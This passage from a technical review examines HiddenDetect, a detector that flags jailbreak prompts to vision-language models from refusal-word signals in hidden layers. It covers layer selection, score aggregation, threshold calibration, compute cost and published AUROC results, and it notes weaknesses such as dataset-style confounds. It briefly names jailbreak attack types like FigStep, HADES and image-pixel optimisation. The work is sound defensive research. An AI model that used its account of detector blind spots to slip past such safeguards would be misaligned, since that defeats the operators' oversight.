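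This is good evidence that the band contains most of the useful signal, but weaker evidence that the rule finds the best band, because Jiang and colleagues didn't try any others. Layers 14 to 27 or 20 to 26 might do just as well or better. The comparison also treats the early layers and the last two as one group, so it doesn't show which of them make detection worse. Moving a window of fixed width through the model and measuring AUROC at each position would answer both questions.

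In this experiment, the harmful FigTxt prompts are text only, while every harmless MM-Vet prompt includes an image, so a layer that responded only to the presence of an image could separate them. The mismatch is the same for all three versions of the detector, but some layers may be more sensitive to it than others, which could explain part of the band's advantage on FigTxt.

The absolute figures are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In the main results for LLaVA, the detector scores 0.997 on FigImg and 0.846 on MM-SafetyBench. The band-only version in the ablation scores far lower on FigImg and far higher on MM-SafetyBench, and it doesn't match the main results for CogVLM or Qwen-VL either. The ablation sums the layer scores slightly more simply, but Jiang and colleagues say this has a negligible effect. They don't name the model used in the ablation. The three versions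 rank in the same order on all three test sets, and that ranking may well hold, but the size of the gains is uncertain.

### Making the band's layers stronger

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the layers in the band affect the model's behaviour. They multiplied the weights of some of LLaVA's layers by 1.1 or 1.2 and counted how often the model refused harmless queries that contain alarming words. They adapted this test from Li and colleagues (2024), who used it to study safety layers in language models. They paired every query with the same harmless image to make image-and-text prompts.

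| Weights multiplied by | Layers 16–22 | Layers 23–29 | Layers 16–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (unchanged) | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| 1.1 | 40 | 43 | 47 |
| 1.2 | 39 | 44 | 49 |

Scaling the whole band raised refusals from 33 to 47 and then 49. This is causal evidence, not just a correlation, and it suggests that the band does more than reflect a decision already made in earlier layers.

However, the experiment doesn't test layers outside the band. Scaling layers 2 to 15 might have produced just as many extra refusals, in which case layers 16 to 29 would not be special. The larger effect of scaling the whole band could come from changing 14 layers instead of 7. Jiang and colleagues also don't give the number of queries, so readers can't tell whether 16 additional refusals is a large increase in the refusal rate.

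The experiment provides little evidence about detection, because it includes no harmful prompts and measures the model's replies instead of the detector's scores. Every extra refusal is a mistake, since the queries are harmless. If anything, the result is a reason to check HiddenDetect for false alarms, because the layers it counts seem to push the model towards refusal when a harmless prompt contains an alarming word.

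### How much twelve examples can settle

Jiang and colleagues report one band for LLaVA from one set of examples and do not measure how it would vary with other examples. The uncertainty could be considerable. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.006 at some layer, the standard error of the discrepancy would be about 0.0035, roughly a quarter of the 0.013 gap between the peak scores of the malicious and benign queries in their illustration.

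Every layer's discrepancy comes from the same prompts, so some of this error cancels when the rule compares one layer with another. A prompt that scores unusually high at every layer raises the final layer's discrepancy along with the rest. But the rule is vulnerable to errors at single layers because the band includes everything between the first and last layers that pass. In the eight-layer example, if one odd prompt raised layer 0 from 0 to 0.05, the band would run from 0 to 6 instead of 3 to 6, adding three layers with little or no signal.

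A developer could check how much the band depends on the choice of examples by leaving out one prompt at a time and recomputing the band from the stored scores. This gives twelve alternative bands without running the model again. If the boundaries move by only a layer or two, the choice of examples hardly matters. New sets of examples would be a better test, since leaving out one prompt can't reveal a bias that all twelve prompts share.

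Even a stable band could fail against some attacks, because the rule fixes the band in advance for all inputs. An attack that delays the refusal signal until later layers could move part of the signal out of the band.

The rule also ignores how much the scores vary within each group. Here are two invented layers.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scores | five at 0.010, one at 0.070 | three at 0.014, three at 0.016 |
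| Safe scores | three at 0.011, three at 0.013 | three at 0.009, three at 0.011 |
| Discrepancy | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| AUROC | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Layer A has the larger discrepancy only because one unsafe prompt scores very high. The other five unsafe prompts all score below the safe ones. Layer B separates safe and unsafe prompts perfectly, but the rule would still select layer A.

### Ranking layers by how well they separate paired prompts

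Hua and colleagues account for this variation when choosing layers. They use SGXSTest, a set of 100 pairs of text prompts, each with a benign and a malicious prompt in almost the same words. For instance, a pair might ask how to kill a computer process and how to kill a person. Because the two prompts share most of their words and style, a difference between their hidden states is more likely to reflect harmfulness than it is with HiddenDetect's twelve examples.

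At each layer, the method computes three measures from the whole hidden state at the last position of the prompt, again without using the refusal words.

The first is the margin. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, fits a flat boundary between the benign and malicious hidden states with as wide a gap around it as possible, while allowing some errors. The margin is the width of this gap, $2 / \lVert w \rVert$, where $w$ is the vector of weights that defines the boundary.

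The second is the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance to its own group, $a$, with its average distance to the other group, $b$:

$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

If a prompt is on average 2 units from its own group and 5 from the other, its silhouette is (5 − 2)/5, or 0.6. A negative silhouette means the prompt is closer to the other group. The layer's score is the average silhouette over all prompts.

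The third measure divides the distance between the two groups' averages by the typical spread within the groups. Applying this idea to the invented layer scores above, with the average distance from the group mean as the spread, gives about 0.9 for layer A and 5 for layer B, so layer B correctly ranks first.

Hua and colleagues put the measures on a common scale before averaging them. For each measure, they subtract the median over all layers, divide by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values) and convert the result to a number between 0 and 1. A layer at the median on all three measures would score 0.5.

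Unlike the other two measures, the margin depends on the size of the hidden states. Doubling every hidden state allows a margin twice as wide without making the groups any easier to separate. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so this could favour later layers. The error bound that Hua and colleagues cite depends on the margin relative to the size of the largest hidden state, but their layer score uses the margin alone, and they don't mention rescaling the hidden states for this step.

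In spite of that, their method chose earlier layers than HiddenDetect's rule for two of the three models.

| Model | HiddenDetect's band | Top three layers for Hua and colleagues | Layers in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B | 16–29 | 14–16 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22–26 | 20–22 | 22 |
| InternVL3-8B | 18–24 | 20–22 | 20–22 |

The one layer that LLaVA and Qwen have in common may not be meaningful. Some software counts the input vectors as layer 0 and some doesn't, so layer numbers from different papers can be off by one.

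For LLaVA and Qwen, harmful and harmless prompts seem easiest to separate in layers shortly before those where the refusal words are most useful. This fits Zhou and colleagues' account, in which recognition of harm comes before the words of a refusal. This pattern may also arise because the logit lens tends to work better in later layers.

Hua and colleagues compared their layer-ranking score with HiddenDetect's discrepancy on LLaVA and Qwen. Across the layers, their score had a correlation above 0.8 with detection performance, and they conclude that it picks better layers. But they measured performance with their own two detectors, which use the whole hidden state. HiddenDetect uses only the match with 20 words, so the best layers for their detectors may not be the best for HiddenDetect. Without a run of HiddenDetect on layers 14 to 16, their result doesn't show that counting those layers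 would improve it.

### How stable the ranking is

Unlike Jiang and colleagues, Hua and colleagues repeated their selection with other prompts, testing four alternative sets on LLaVA. They compared each resulting ranking of the layers with the original using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical.

| Prompts used to rank the layers | Rank correlation with the original | Top three layers, best first |
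|---|---|---|
| SGXSTest (original) | – | 16, 15, 14 |
| XSTest, another hand-made set of safe and unsafe prompts | 0.95 | 18, 16, 17 |
| 100 benign and 100 malicious prompts, chosen at random | 0.83 | 20, 17, 19 |
| Their detectors' training data, a mix of text and image prompts | 0.83 | 17, 18, 16 |
| Malicious prompts paired with the most similar benign ones | 0.64 | 17, 16, 20 |

Every set gives layers between 14 and 20, so the broad result holds, but the exact choice is less stable. None of the alternatives has layer 14 or 15 in its top three, and one shares no layer with the original three. Two of the sets include layer 20, although Hua and colleagues describe the chosen layers as falling consistently between 14 and 18.

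These shifts may matter little in practice. Layer 17, which ranked first with the training data, gave a slightly higher AUROC than layer 16. Images don't seem to affect the choice of layers much, since more than a third of the training prompts include one and the top layers remained close to the original ones.

The results give some idea of how stable HiddenDetect's band might be, but they can't show it directly because the two methods measure different things. Even with 100 or more prompts in each group, the top layers moved by as much as four places, and HiddenDetect's rule uses only six prompts in each group. A wide band like LLaVA's could keep most of its layers after a shift of that size, but Qwen2.5-VL's five-layer band would keep only one.

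Collecting more examples would take modest effort. Hua and colleagues report that their full analysis of a 32-layer model takes less than five minutes on a single graphics processor. *SALLIE* uses validation data to choose its range of layers. At each layer in the range, it finds the known prompts closest to the new one, computes the fraction that are malicious and averages these fractions across layers. HiddenDetect could also use labelled prompts to choose its band, by trying different start and end layers and keeping the pair with the highest AUROC. A 32-layer model has only 528 possible bands, and the layer scores need to be computed just once.

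## Combining the layers and setting the threshold

Once the layer band is known, HiddenDetect sums a prompt's layer scores, applies a small correction, and compares the resulting detection score with a threshold. Choosing the threshold is harder because the method doesn't provide one.

### Adding up the layer scores

Jiang and colleagues combine the layer scores with the trapezoidal rule, a standard way to estimate the area under a curve. On a plot of score against layer number, straight lines join neighbouring points. The strip under each line is one unit wide, so its area is the average of the two scores. The detection score is the total area of the strips.

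For a band of four layers with scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.12 and 0.16, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.10+0.14}{2} + \frac{0.14+0.12}{2} + \frac{0.12+0.16}{2} = 0.12 + 0.13 + 0.14 = 0.39$$

An inner layer belongs to two strips and contributes half its score to each, so it counts in full. The first and last layers belong to only one strip and count half. For a band from layer $s$ to layer $e$, the detection score $D$ is therefore the plain sum minus half the two end values:

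$$D = \sum_{l=s}^{e} F_l - \frac{F_s + F_e}{2}$$

In the example, subtracting half the sum of the end values (0.13) from the plain sum (0.52) again gives 0.39. This area appears as "AUC" in the paper's formula, but it is unrelated to AUROC, which measures the detector's accuracy over many prompts.

Jiang and colleagues used a plain sum in one experiment and report that the difference from the trapezoidal total was negligible, but they don't show the two versions side by side. The claim is plausible for LLaVA's 14-layer band, where the first and last layers each carry 3.8% of the total weight under the trapezoidal rule and 7.1% in a plain sum. If each prompt's score is the same at every layer, the trapezoidal total is 13/14 of the plain sum for every prompt, so the ranking of prompts doesn't change.

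The choice between a plain sum and the trapezoidal rule can matter more in a short band. With five layers, the trapezoidal rule lowers each end layer's weight from 20% to 12.5%. The two rules can also rank prompts differently. A second prompt with scores of 0.06, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.08 has a plain sum of 0.50, below the first prompt's 0.52, but a trapezoidal total of 0.43, above the first prompt's 0.39. If the band has only one layer, the trapezoidal rule has no strips to add, so every prompt scores zero.

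Giving the end layers less weight has an advantage that Jiang and colleagues don't mention. The boundaries of the band are its least certain part, so if a few odd examples add a layer at the edge, that layer contributes only half its score.

Both rules discard information about where in the band the signal appears. For example, a score of 0.01 in all 14 layers gives a trapezoidal total of 0.13, and so does a score of 0.13 in one inner layer with zero in the rest.

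### Why a threshold can't move between models

The total grows with the number of layers because the formula doesn't divide by the length of the band. Suppose every layer scores 0.1, which is higher than real scores but makes the arithmetic easy. LLaVA's layers 16 to 29 form 13 strips and give a total of 1.3. Layers 22 to 26, the band Hua and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-VL, form four strips and give 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the detector would flag the LLaVA prompt and pass the Qwen2.5-VL prompt, although the layers match the refusal words equally well.

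Vocabulary size widens the gap, because every layer score contains the factor $\sqrt{k/V}$. If the refusal tokens' average logit is half the typical size in every layer, a 14-layer band with a vocabulary of 32,000 gives a total of about 0.16, while a five-layer band with a vocabulary of 152,000 gives about 0.023, one seventh as much.

Dividing the total by the number of strips and by $\sqrt{k/V}$ would correct for both factors and put the scores on a common scale. However, models also differ in how strongly they react to harmful and harmless prompts, and no fixed formula removes that difference.

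*SALLIE* needed a new threshold for a new model, even though its score is an average of fractions and so always lies between 0 and 1, however many layers it covers. Its developers chose settings on two models, then applied them to a third, Gemma-4-E2B-it, using reference examples processed by that model. Recalibrating only the threshold raised F1, a measure of accuracy on malicious inputs, from 0.62 to 0.79 for text and from 0.68 to 0.98 for images.

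### What AUROC leaves undecided

Jiang and colleagues call the threshold "configurable" but give no value for it in the paper. They evaluate the detector only by AUROC, which doesn't require a threshold. Some other detectors have default thresholds. GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts, uses 0.25. JailGuard, which checks whether a model's replies change when the input changes slightly, uses 0.025 for images and 0.02 for text.

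A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists for a particular use. Consider two invented detectors:

- With detector A, one harmless prompt in ten scores above every harmful prompt, and the other nine score below them all.
- With detector B, one harmful prompt in ten scores below every harmless prompt, and the other nine score above them all.

Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.90. But B can catch 90% of attacks with no false alarms, while A catches none until it flags 10% of harmless prompts. An operator who can accept false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts could use B but not A.

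Humblot-Renaux and colleagues raise a similar objection in *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance*, which concerns detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. They argue that the usual metrics take too little account of the threshold, and propose a metric that penalises poor separation between the two groups' scores. This matters for HiddenDetect because AUROC treats a gap of 0.001 between the scores of a harmful and a harmless prompt the same as a gap of 0.1, although the smaller gap makes the threshold much easier to misplace.

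HiddenDetect's AUROC results don't set a threshold, so the operator still has to decide how many false alarms to accept and measure how many attacks the detector catches at that level. Jiang and colleagues suggest in their limitations section that future work could adjust the threshold dynamically, but they don't describe a procedure.

### Two ways to calibrate

One option is to cap the false-positive rate by running the detector on harmless prompts and setting the threshold at a high quantile of their scores. For a cap of 1% with 1,000 prompts, the threshold would be the eleventh-highest score, so that ten prompts exceed it.

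*SALLIE* caps the false positive rate at 0.1% on validation data and chooses the threshold that misses the fewest attacks within that limit. With a single score per prompt, this is the lowest threshold that respects the cap, because lowering the threshold never makes the detector miss more attacks. The threshold therefore depends only on the harmless prompts, though the operator still needs harmful examples to measure how many attacks get through.

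The other option is to choose the threshold that gives the best overall accuracy on labelled prompts. Hua and colleagues do this for their own detectors, using part of their training data that they set aside. They maximise a weighted mix of two measures:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{true-positive rate} + (1 - \text{false-positive rate})}{2}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

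Here $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts that the detector flags, $FP$ is the number of harmless prompts that it flags, and $FN$ is the number of harmful prompts that it misses. Balanced accuracy gives harmful and harmless prompts equal weight, however many there are of each. F1 does not count the harmless prompts that the detector correctly passes.

The nine invented prompts from the introduction to AUROC show how the two options can differ. The harmful ones score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and the harmless ones score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

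| Threshold | Attacks caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.513 |
| 5.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 0.775 | 0.750 | 0.763 |
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 0.700 | 0.727 | 0.714 |

With equal weights, a threshold of 5.5 works best for the mix. To avoid any false alarms on these prompts, an operator would need a threshold of at least 8 and would catch only one attack.

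The mix also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the validation data. If there were 500 harmless prompts with the same spread of scores, a threshold of 5.5 would produce 100 false alarms. Its F1 would fall to 0.056 and its average to 0.416, so a threshold of 8.5 would now score higher. Hua and colleagues use equal numbers of benign and malicious prompts in their benchmark, but acknowledge that most real requests are benign and note that an operator can instead set a strict limit, such as a false-positive rate below 1%.

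For HiddenDetect, capping the false-positive rate is usually a better way to set the threshold than tuning it on known attacks. Harmless prompts are easy to collect from ordinary use, and a limit on how often such prompts are flagged is clear to users. The false-positive rate also doesn't depend on which attacks people use, whereas a threshold tuned on known attacks may be wrong for new ones.

### How many harmless prompts it takes

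A small calibration set can make a detector look safer than it is. MM-Vet, the source of the harmless image questions in Jiang and colleagues' tests, has 218 of them. Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold flags none of these. If its true false-positive rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms is $(1-p)^{218}$. This chance falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/218} \approx 0.014$$

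At 95% confidence, the true rate could therefore be as high as about 1.4%. At that rate, the detector would flag roughly 1,400 of every 100,000 harmless requests.

| Harmless prompts with no false alarms | Highest plausible false-positive rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 218 | 1.4% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of prompts. *SALLIE* reports Clopper–Pearson intervals, which use the same reasoning, for error rates of zero. The usual two-sided interval is slightly more cautious and gives 1.7% for 218 prompts.

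The same limit applies if the operator sets the threshold at the highest of the 218 scores. The false-positive rate would then average about 0.5% over many calibration sets, but one set in 20 would give a rate above 1.4%. If the operator instead allows false alarms on up to 1% of the 218 prompts, or two prompts, the threshold would be the third-highest score, and the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.9%.

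Enforcing a false-positive cap of 0.1% requires thousands of harmless prompts. *SALLIE*'s validation set has more than 15,000 across text and images, enough to estimate such a low rate. Even so, the fully calibrated version with Phi-3.5 had a false-positive rate of 0.5% on its text tests, five times the cap. The exact ratio is uncertain because the test set had only about 1,000 harmless inputs in total, so the rate reflects a handful of false alarms. But the developers warn that the rate can differ from the cap when the test data come from different sources.

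### When to recalibrate

The calculations above assume that future requests resemble the calibration prompts. Several ordinary changes to a system can break this assumption.

A new template or system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, placed before the conversation) can change the hidden state at the last position even for the same user request. A new model version changes the hidden states and possibly the unembedding matrix, so the operator should choose the band again before setting the threshold.

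A threshold set on holiday photographs may not suit screenshots, medical scans or documents, because printed words or unusual subjects could change the logits of the refusal tokens. *SALLIE* uses separate thresholds for text-only and visual inputs. HiddenDetect could do the same, since the operator knows whether a request includes an image.

Small shifts in the layer scores add up when the band is wide. If a new template raises every layer score by 0.002, LLaVA's total rises by 0.026. Suppose the totals for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A threshold of 0.147 would flag 1% of them before the template change and about 15% after it.

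If an update shifts the scores of harmful and harmless prompts by the same amount, the ranking of prompts stays the same and so does AUROC. Measuring AUROC again would therefore not reveal that the threshold is out of date. A simple check is to track the share of requests that the detector flags. If attacks are rare, a sudden rise in that share after an update probably means the threshold needs to be reset.

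Recalibrating with a cap requires only a fresh set of harmless prompts. Hua and colleagues found that LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B took 0.638 seconds to process an input, so 3,000 prompts would take about half an hour.

### Computing cost

Most of HiddenDetect's extra computation comes from applying the unembedding matrix to the layers in the band. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000, this takes about 131 million multiplications per layer, or 1.8 billion for 14 layers. A 7-billion-parameter model uses each weight about once per token, so it needs roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, or about 4 trillion for an image that fills 576 positions. The detector adds around 0.05% to that total.

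Blocking a flagged prompt also avoids the computation needed to generate a reply. Processing even one token of that reply would take more arithmetic than the detector used.

A developer could reduce the cost further by avoiding the full logit vector. The layer score needs only the sum of the refusal logits and the length of the logit vector, and the length follows from

$$\lVert W h_l \rVert^2 = h_l^\top (W^\top W)\, h_l$$

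The matrix $W^\top W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and doesn't depend on the prompt, so a program can compute it once. Each layer then takes about 17 million multiplications instead of 131 million.

If the code needlessly applies the unembedding matrix at every position instead of only the last one, the amount of computation grows with the length of the prompt. For 576 positions and 14 layers, it would take about 1 trillion multiplications, a quarter of the number needed to process the image.

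Jiang and colleagues say HiddenDetect adds minimal overhead, but they don't report timings. Hua and colleagues timed their own two detectors, which also use hidden states from the protected model. These added 0.026 and 0.036 seconds to LLaVA's 0.638, or about 4% and 5.5%. Most of the extra time came from a small network with around a million weights, which does far less arithmetic than the model. Fixed overhead, such as starting each operation on the graphics processor, probably accounts for much of that time. HiddenDetect may therefore also add more than 0.05% in practice, though the increase should be small.

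Other methods need much more computation. GradSafe requires a backward pass to compute gradients. JailGuard creates eight altered copies of each input by default and generates a reply to each one.

Nian and colleagues compared the detection times of their own detector, JailDAM, and several others, including HiddenDetect. JailDAM was about 60 times faster than the runner-up, a fine-tuned model called VLGuard, so HiddenDetect took at least that many times as long as JailDAM. But JailDAM uses CLIP, a separate encoder for text and images, and doesn't run the vision-language model. Most of HiddenDetect's time is spent running that model, so it adds little for an operator who would run the model anyway. The comparison is more relevant to someone who would run an open model solely to screen requests for another system, since the whole pass would then be extra computation.

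*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its detector improves efficiency by up to 62.7%, and counts HiddenDetect among the methods slowed by hand-crafted rules. Scoring the refusal words is unlikely to cause a large delay because it takes so little arithmetic. The paper's detector also reads hidden states at the last position, then applies a linear classifier to each layer and a small network to the results. Any large difference in speed from HiddenDetect would more likely come from the implementation, such as unembedding every position.

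## Detection accuracy on jailbreak test sets

Jiang and colleagues report that HiddenDetect separates harmful from harmless prompts better than any detector they compared it with. Other research groups have since tested it on attacks and harmless prompts they chose themselves. Their results range from nearly perfect to worse than chance, depending on those choices and on the model.

### The four test sets

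Jiang and colleagues used two text-only test sets and two with images.

| Test set | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 200 unsafe questions | 250 safe questions in ten categories |
| FigTxt | Text instructions from FigStep | 300 questions written for this test |
| FigImg | FigStep's images of harmful headings above empty lists, on ten topics | All 218 image questions in MM-Vet |
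| MM-SafetyBench | Requests made through printed text, generated pictures, both together, or text alone | The same 218 questions |

FigTxt controls for prompt format. Half of its harmless prompts are direct questions and the other half copy FigStep's step-by-step format, so a detector that responds only to the format would raise many false alarms. The image tests lack this control because MM-Vet consists of ordinary questions that test skills such as recognising objects and reading text.

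The tests label a prompt as harmful based on what it asks for, whether or not the model complies. Many of these attacks probably fail without any detector. When Nian and colleagues ran samples from the same sources on undefended models, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused 28% of the MM-SafetyBench prompts and 52% of the FigStep prompts, while CogVLM refused 14% and 18%. Prompts that the model already refuses should be easier for a refusal detector to catch, but catching them matters less.

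### The published results

GradSafe, which compares gradients, is the only other method that Jiang and colleagues mark as training-free, and it was the strongest of the other detectors on every test set.

| Model | Detector | XSTest | FigTxt | MM-SafetyBench | FigImg | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | HiddenDetect | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 |
| | GradSafe | 0.714 | 0.831 | 0.889 | 0.760 | 0.798 |
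| CogVLM | HiddenDetect | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 |
| | GradSafe | 0.678 | 0.809 | 0.872 | 0.744 | 0.776 |
| Qwen-VL | HiddenDetect | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 |
| | GradSafe | 0.617 | 0.762 | 0.812 | 0.692 | 0.721 |

HiddenDetect's average AUROC is between 0.10 and 0.13 higher than GradSafe's on all three models. Both detectors do worst on Qwen-VL.

LLaVA's main results, 0.997 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 on FigImg, are close to those of the band-only detector in the paper's layer ablation, which scored 0.977 and 0.830. The gap is larger on FigTxt (0.976 against 0.925), probably because the ablation replaced the 300 harmless text questions with MM-Vet. The image columns are easy to swap when comparing the two tables, because the main table puts MM-SafetyBench first and the ablation puts FigImg first.

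An AUROC of 0.997 means that the detector catches at least 94% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%. Let $t$ be the true-positive rate at that point. The curve can't rise above $t$ before then, so the area above it is at least $0.05(1-t)$. That area is 0.003, so $1-t$ is at most 0.06. For FigImg the area above the curve is 0.154, which is too large for the same calculation to give a lower bound above zero.

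Some other results suggest that the harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than harmfulness. A detector based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, scored 0.825 on MM-SafetyBench with LLaVA. Perplexity doesn't measure harm, so much of that score probably comes from differences in wording.

GPT-4V, which served as a judge, had an AUROC 0.026 lower for CogVLM than for LLaVA on three of the four test sets and 0.023 lower on the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-4V's accuracy shouldn't depend on the model if it judged only the prompts, so it may have judged each model's replies instead.

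### A weaker result on the same model

Nian and colleagues used HiddenDetect as a baseline for their detector, JailDAM. They ran it on LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B, the model for which Jiang and colleagues had reported their best results, and on its 13-billion-parameter version. The harmless prompts again came from MM-Vet. The 528 attacks came from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, which contains 20,000 text jailbreaks and 8,000 image-based ones.

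| Detector and model | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA-1.6 7B | 0.827 | 0.577 | 0.833 | 0.805 |
| HiddenDetect, LLaVA-1.6 13B | 0.830 | 0.862 | 0.863 | 0.843 |
| GradSafe, LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.851 | 0.680 | 0.908 | 0.851 |
| GradSafe, LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.749 | 0.413 | 0.592 | 0.672 |
| JailDAM | 0.947 | 0.961 | 0.947 | 0.955 |

For the 7B model, AUROC falls from 0.997 to 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench and from 0.846 to 0.577 on FigStep images. HiddenDetect also no longer outperforms GradSafe with the smaller models, though it still clearly outperforms it with the larger ones. The comparison is slightly uneven because GradSafe ran on an older version of LLaVA.

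All eight HiddenDetect figures in Hua and colleagues' table match those of Nian and colleagues to the last digit, so they are evidently copied and not the result of a second replication.

### What could explain the gap

Chance is the one explanation that the published numbers can test. Nian and colleagues show the mix of attacks in a chart, and their results also allow a check on it. When every attack type faces the same harmless prompts, the overall AUROC is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by the number of attacks. A split of 328 attacks from MM-SafetyBench, 50 from FigStep and 150 from JailBreakV-28K reproduces the overall figure for the 7B model:

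$$\frac{328 \times 0.827 + 50 \times 0.577 + 150 \times 0.833}{528} = 0.805$$

The same split also gives the right overall figures for the 13B model and for GradSafe with the 7B model.

The FigStep result has a standard error of about 0.046, using a standard approximation for 50 attacks and 218 harmless prompts. The true value for similar prompts therefore plausibly lies between 0.49 and 0.67, well below 0.846. The standard error on MM-SafetyBench is about 0.017, a tenth of the gap. Random sampling alone can't explain either difference.

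The other explanations are conjecture, because Nian and colleagues don't state which layer band, prompt format or code version they used.

They may have used a different band of layers. In the layer ablation, counting every layer lowered AUROC to 0.640 on FigImg, so a poorly chosen band could account for most of the drop on FigStep. It would explain the drop on MM-SafetyBench less easily, because counting every layer still gave 0.960 there. For AUROC to fall to 0.827, the band would have to leave out many of the useful layers.

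A different template or system prompt would change every score and could affect both test sets. The drop would then depend on how the change affected attacks relative to harmless prompts.

HiddenDetect's code may also have changed between the preprint and the conference version, possibly in its token list or layer selection. Nian and colleagues released their paper in April 2025 and cite the preprint.

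Random sampling doesn't explain the gap, but the choice of attacks could contribute to it. MM-SafetyBench has 13 scenarios, ranging from malware and hate speech to legal, financial and health advice. A request for legal advice is unlikely to make a model favour words such as "deadly" or "criminal". If one group drew more of its prompts from the advice scenarios, its AUROC would probably be lower.

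The 13B model's results make a single general error less likely. It scores 0.862 on FigStep, far above the 7B model's 0.577, but the two models score almost the same on MM-SafetyBench. Either the larger model has a much clearer refusal signal for FigStep, or something went wrong with FigStep in the 7B run. Running the paper's current code on the same 528 attacks, with the layer band and template published alongside the results, would settle most of these questions.

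### High scores from dataset style

In every image test so far, the attacks come from one set of sources and the harmless prompts from another, so a detector can do well by telling the sources apart.

Suppose a detector checks only whether an image contains printed text. If 90% of the attack images and 20% of the harmless images contain text, its AUROC is 0.85, although it doesn't measure harm. If the tester replaces the harmless images with images of road signs, receipts and book covers, so that 90% of them contain text too, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

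Hua and colleagues showed how far this can go in the setup that Nian and colleagues designed. They took 414 questions from MM-Vet v2, an extended version of MM-Vet, and recorded LLaVA's hidden states at layer 16. They then measured how far each test prompt was from this harmless group, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the prompt's hidden state, $\mu$ is the average for the harmless group and $\Sigma$ describes how the group varies in each direction. The distance measures a deviation relative to the group's usual spread. If one coordinate typically varies by 1 and another by 10, a deviation of 5 is large in the first coordinate but ordinary in the second.

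This method's setup uses no attacks or harmful prompts. It measures only how much a prompt differs from those in MM-Vet v2. Its overall AUROC was still 0.994, with 0.992 on MM-SafetyBench and 0.996 on FigStep.

LLaVA's hidden states also contain information about harm, so this result alone doesn't prove that style is responsible. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated the test with FLAVA, a general-purpose image and text encoder separate from the protected model, and the same distance measure scored 0.977. On their own benchmark, which mixes many sources of harmless and harmful prompts, the best classifier on FLAVA's vectors scored only 0.617.

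JailDAM learns what harmless inputs look like and flags those that don't fit. When Hua and colleagues also tested it on harmless data from other fields, including questions about medical scans, its AUROC fell from 0.913 to 0.706. It still caught 95% of the attacks, but the share of its alarms that were correct dropped from 95% to 57% because it flagged many unfamiliar harmless prompts.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From “Sure” to “Sorry”*, found a similar problem in detectors trained on both attacks and harmless prompts. They trained a separate linear classifier on each layer's hidden states, using one type of attack and harmless prompts from MM-Vet. For nearly every layer, accuracy was close to 100% on held-out prompts from the same sources. But when they tested the classifiers for Janus-Pro, a newer vision-language model, on other attacks and harmless prompts, each layer's lowest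 accuracy on any test set was below 80%.

The harmless training data mattered even for the improved detector, which uses selected parts of the hidden states from several layers. The table shows the share of harmless prompts that this detector flagged on LLaVA when the harmless training data varied and the training attacks stayed the same.

| Harmless training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text-only prompts |
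|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet (open image questions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| MM-Bench (multiple-choice image questions) | 16.8% | 0.0% | 34.6% |
| Text-only prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% |

No detector in the table raised false alarms on the type of prompt it was trained on. Gan and colleagues suggest that the detectors in the lower two rows relied partly on superficial cues, such as the presence of an image or a fixed set of answers.

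HiddenDetect is less exposed to this problem because its score is not fitted to MM-Vet. Differences in topic or format can still affect the score, and can raise or lower AUROC.

### Changing only the harmless prompts

*Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* directly tests this effect. Liang and colleagues ran HiddenDetect on the same attacks twice, pairing them first with 400 harmless questions from SEED-Bench and then with 400 from MM-Vet v2. The attack scores stayed the same, so any change in AUROC came from the harmless prompts.

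They used five attacks:

- MML encrypts the request and has the model decode it from the image and text.
- JOOD transforms the input into an unusual form.
- HADES constructs a harmful image and also perturbs it.
- VAJM optimises the pixels of an image.
- UMK optimises an image together with a text prefix.

HADES came with its own prompts. For the rest, Liang and colleagues applied the attack to 400 unsafe prompts from MM-SafetyBench.

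The table gives HiddenDetect's AUROC with each set of harmless prompts.

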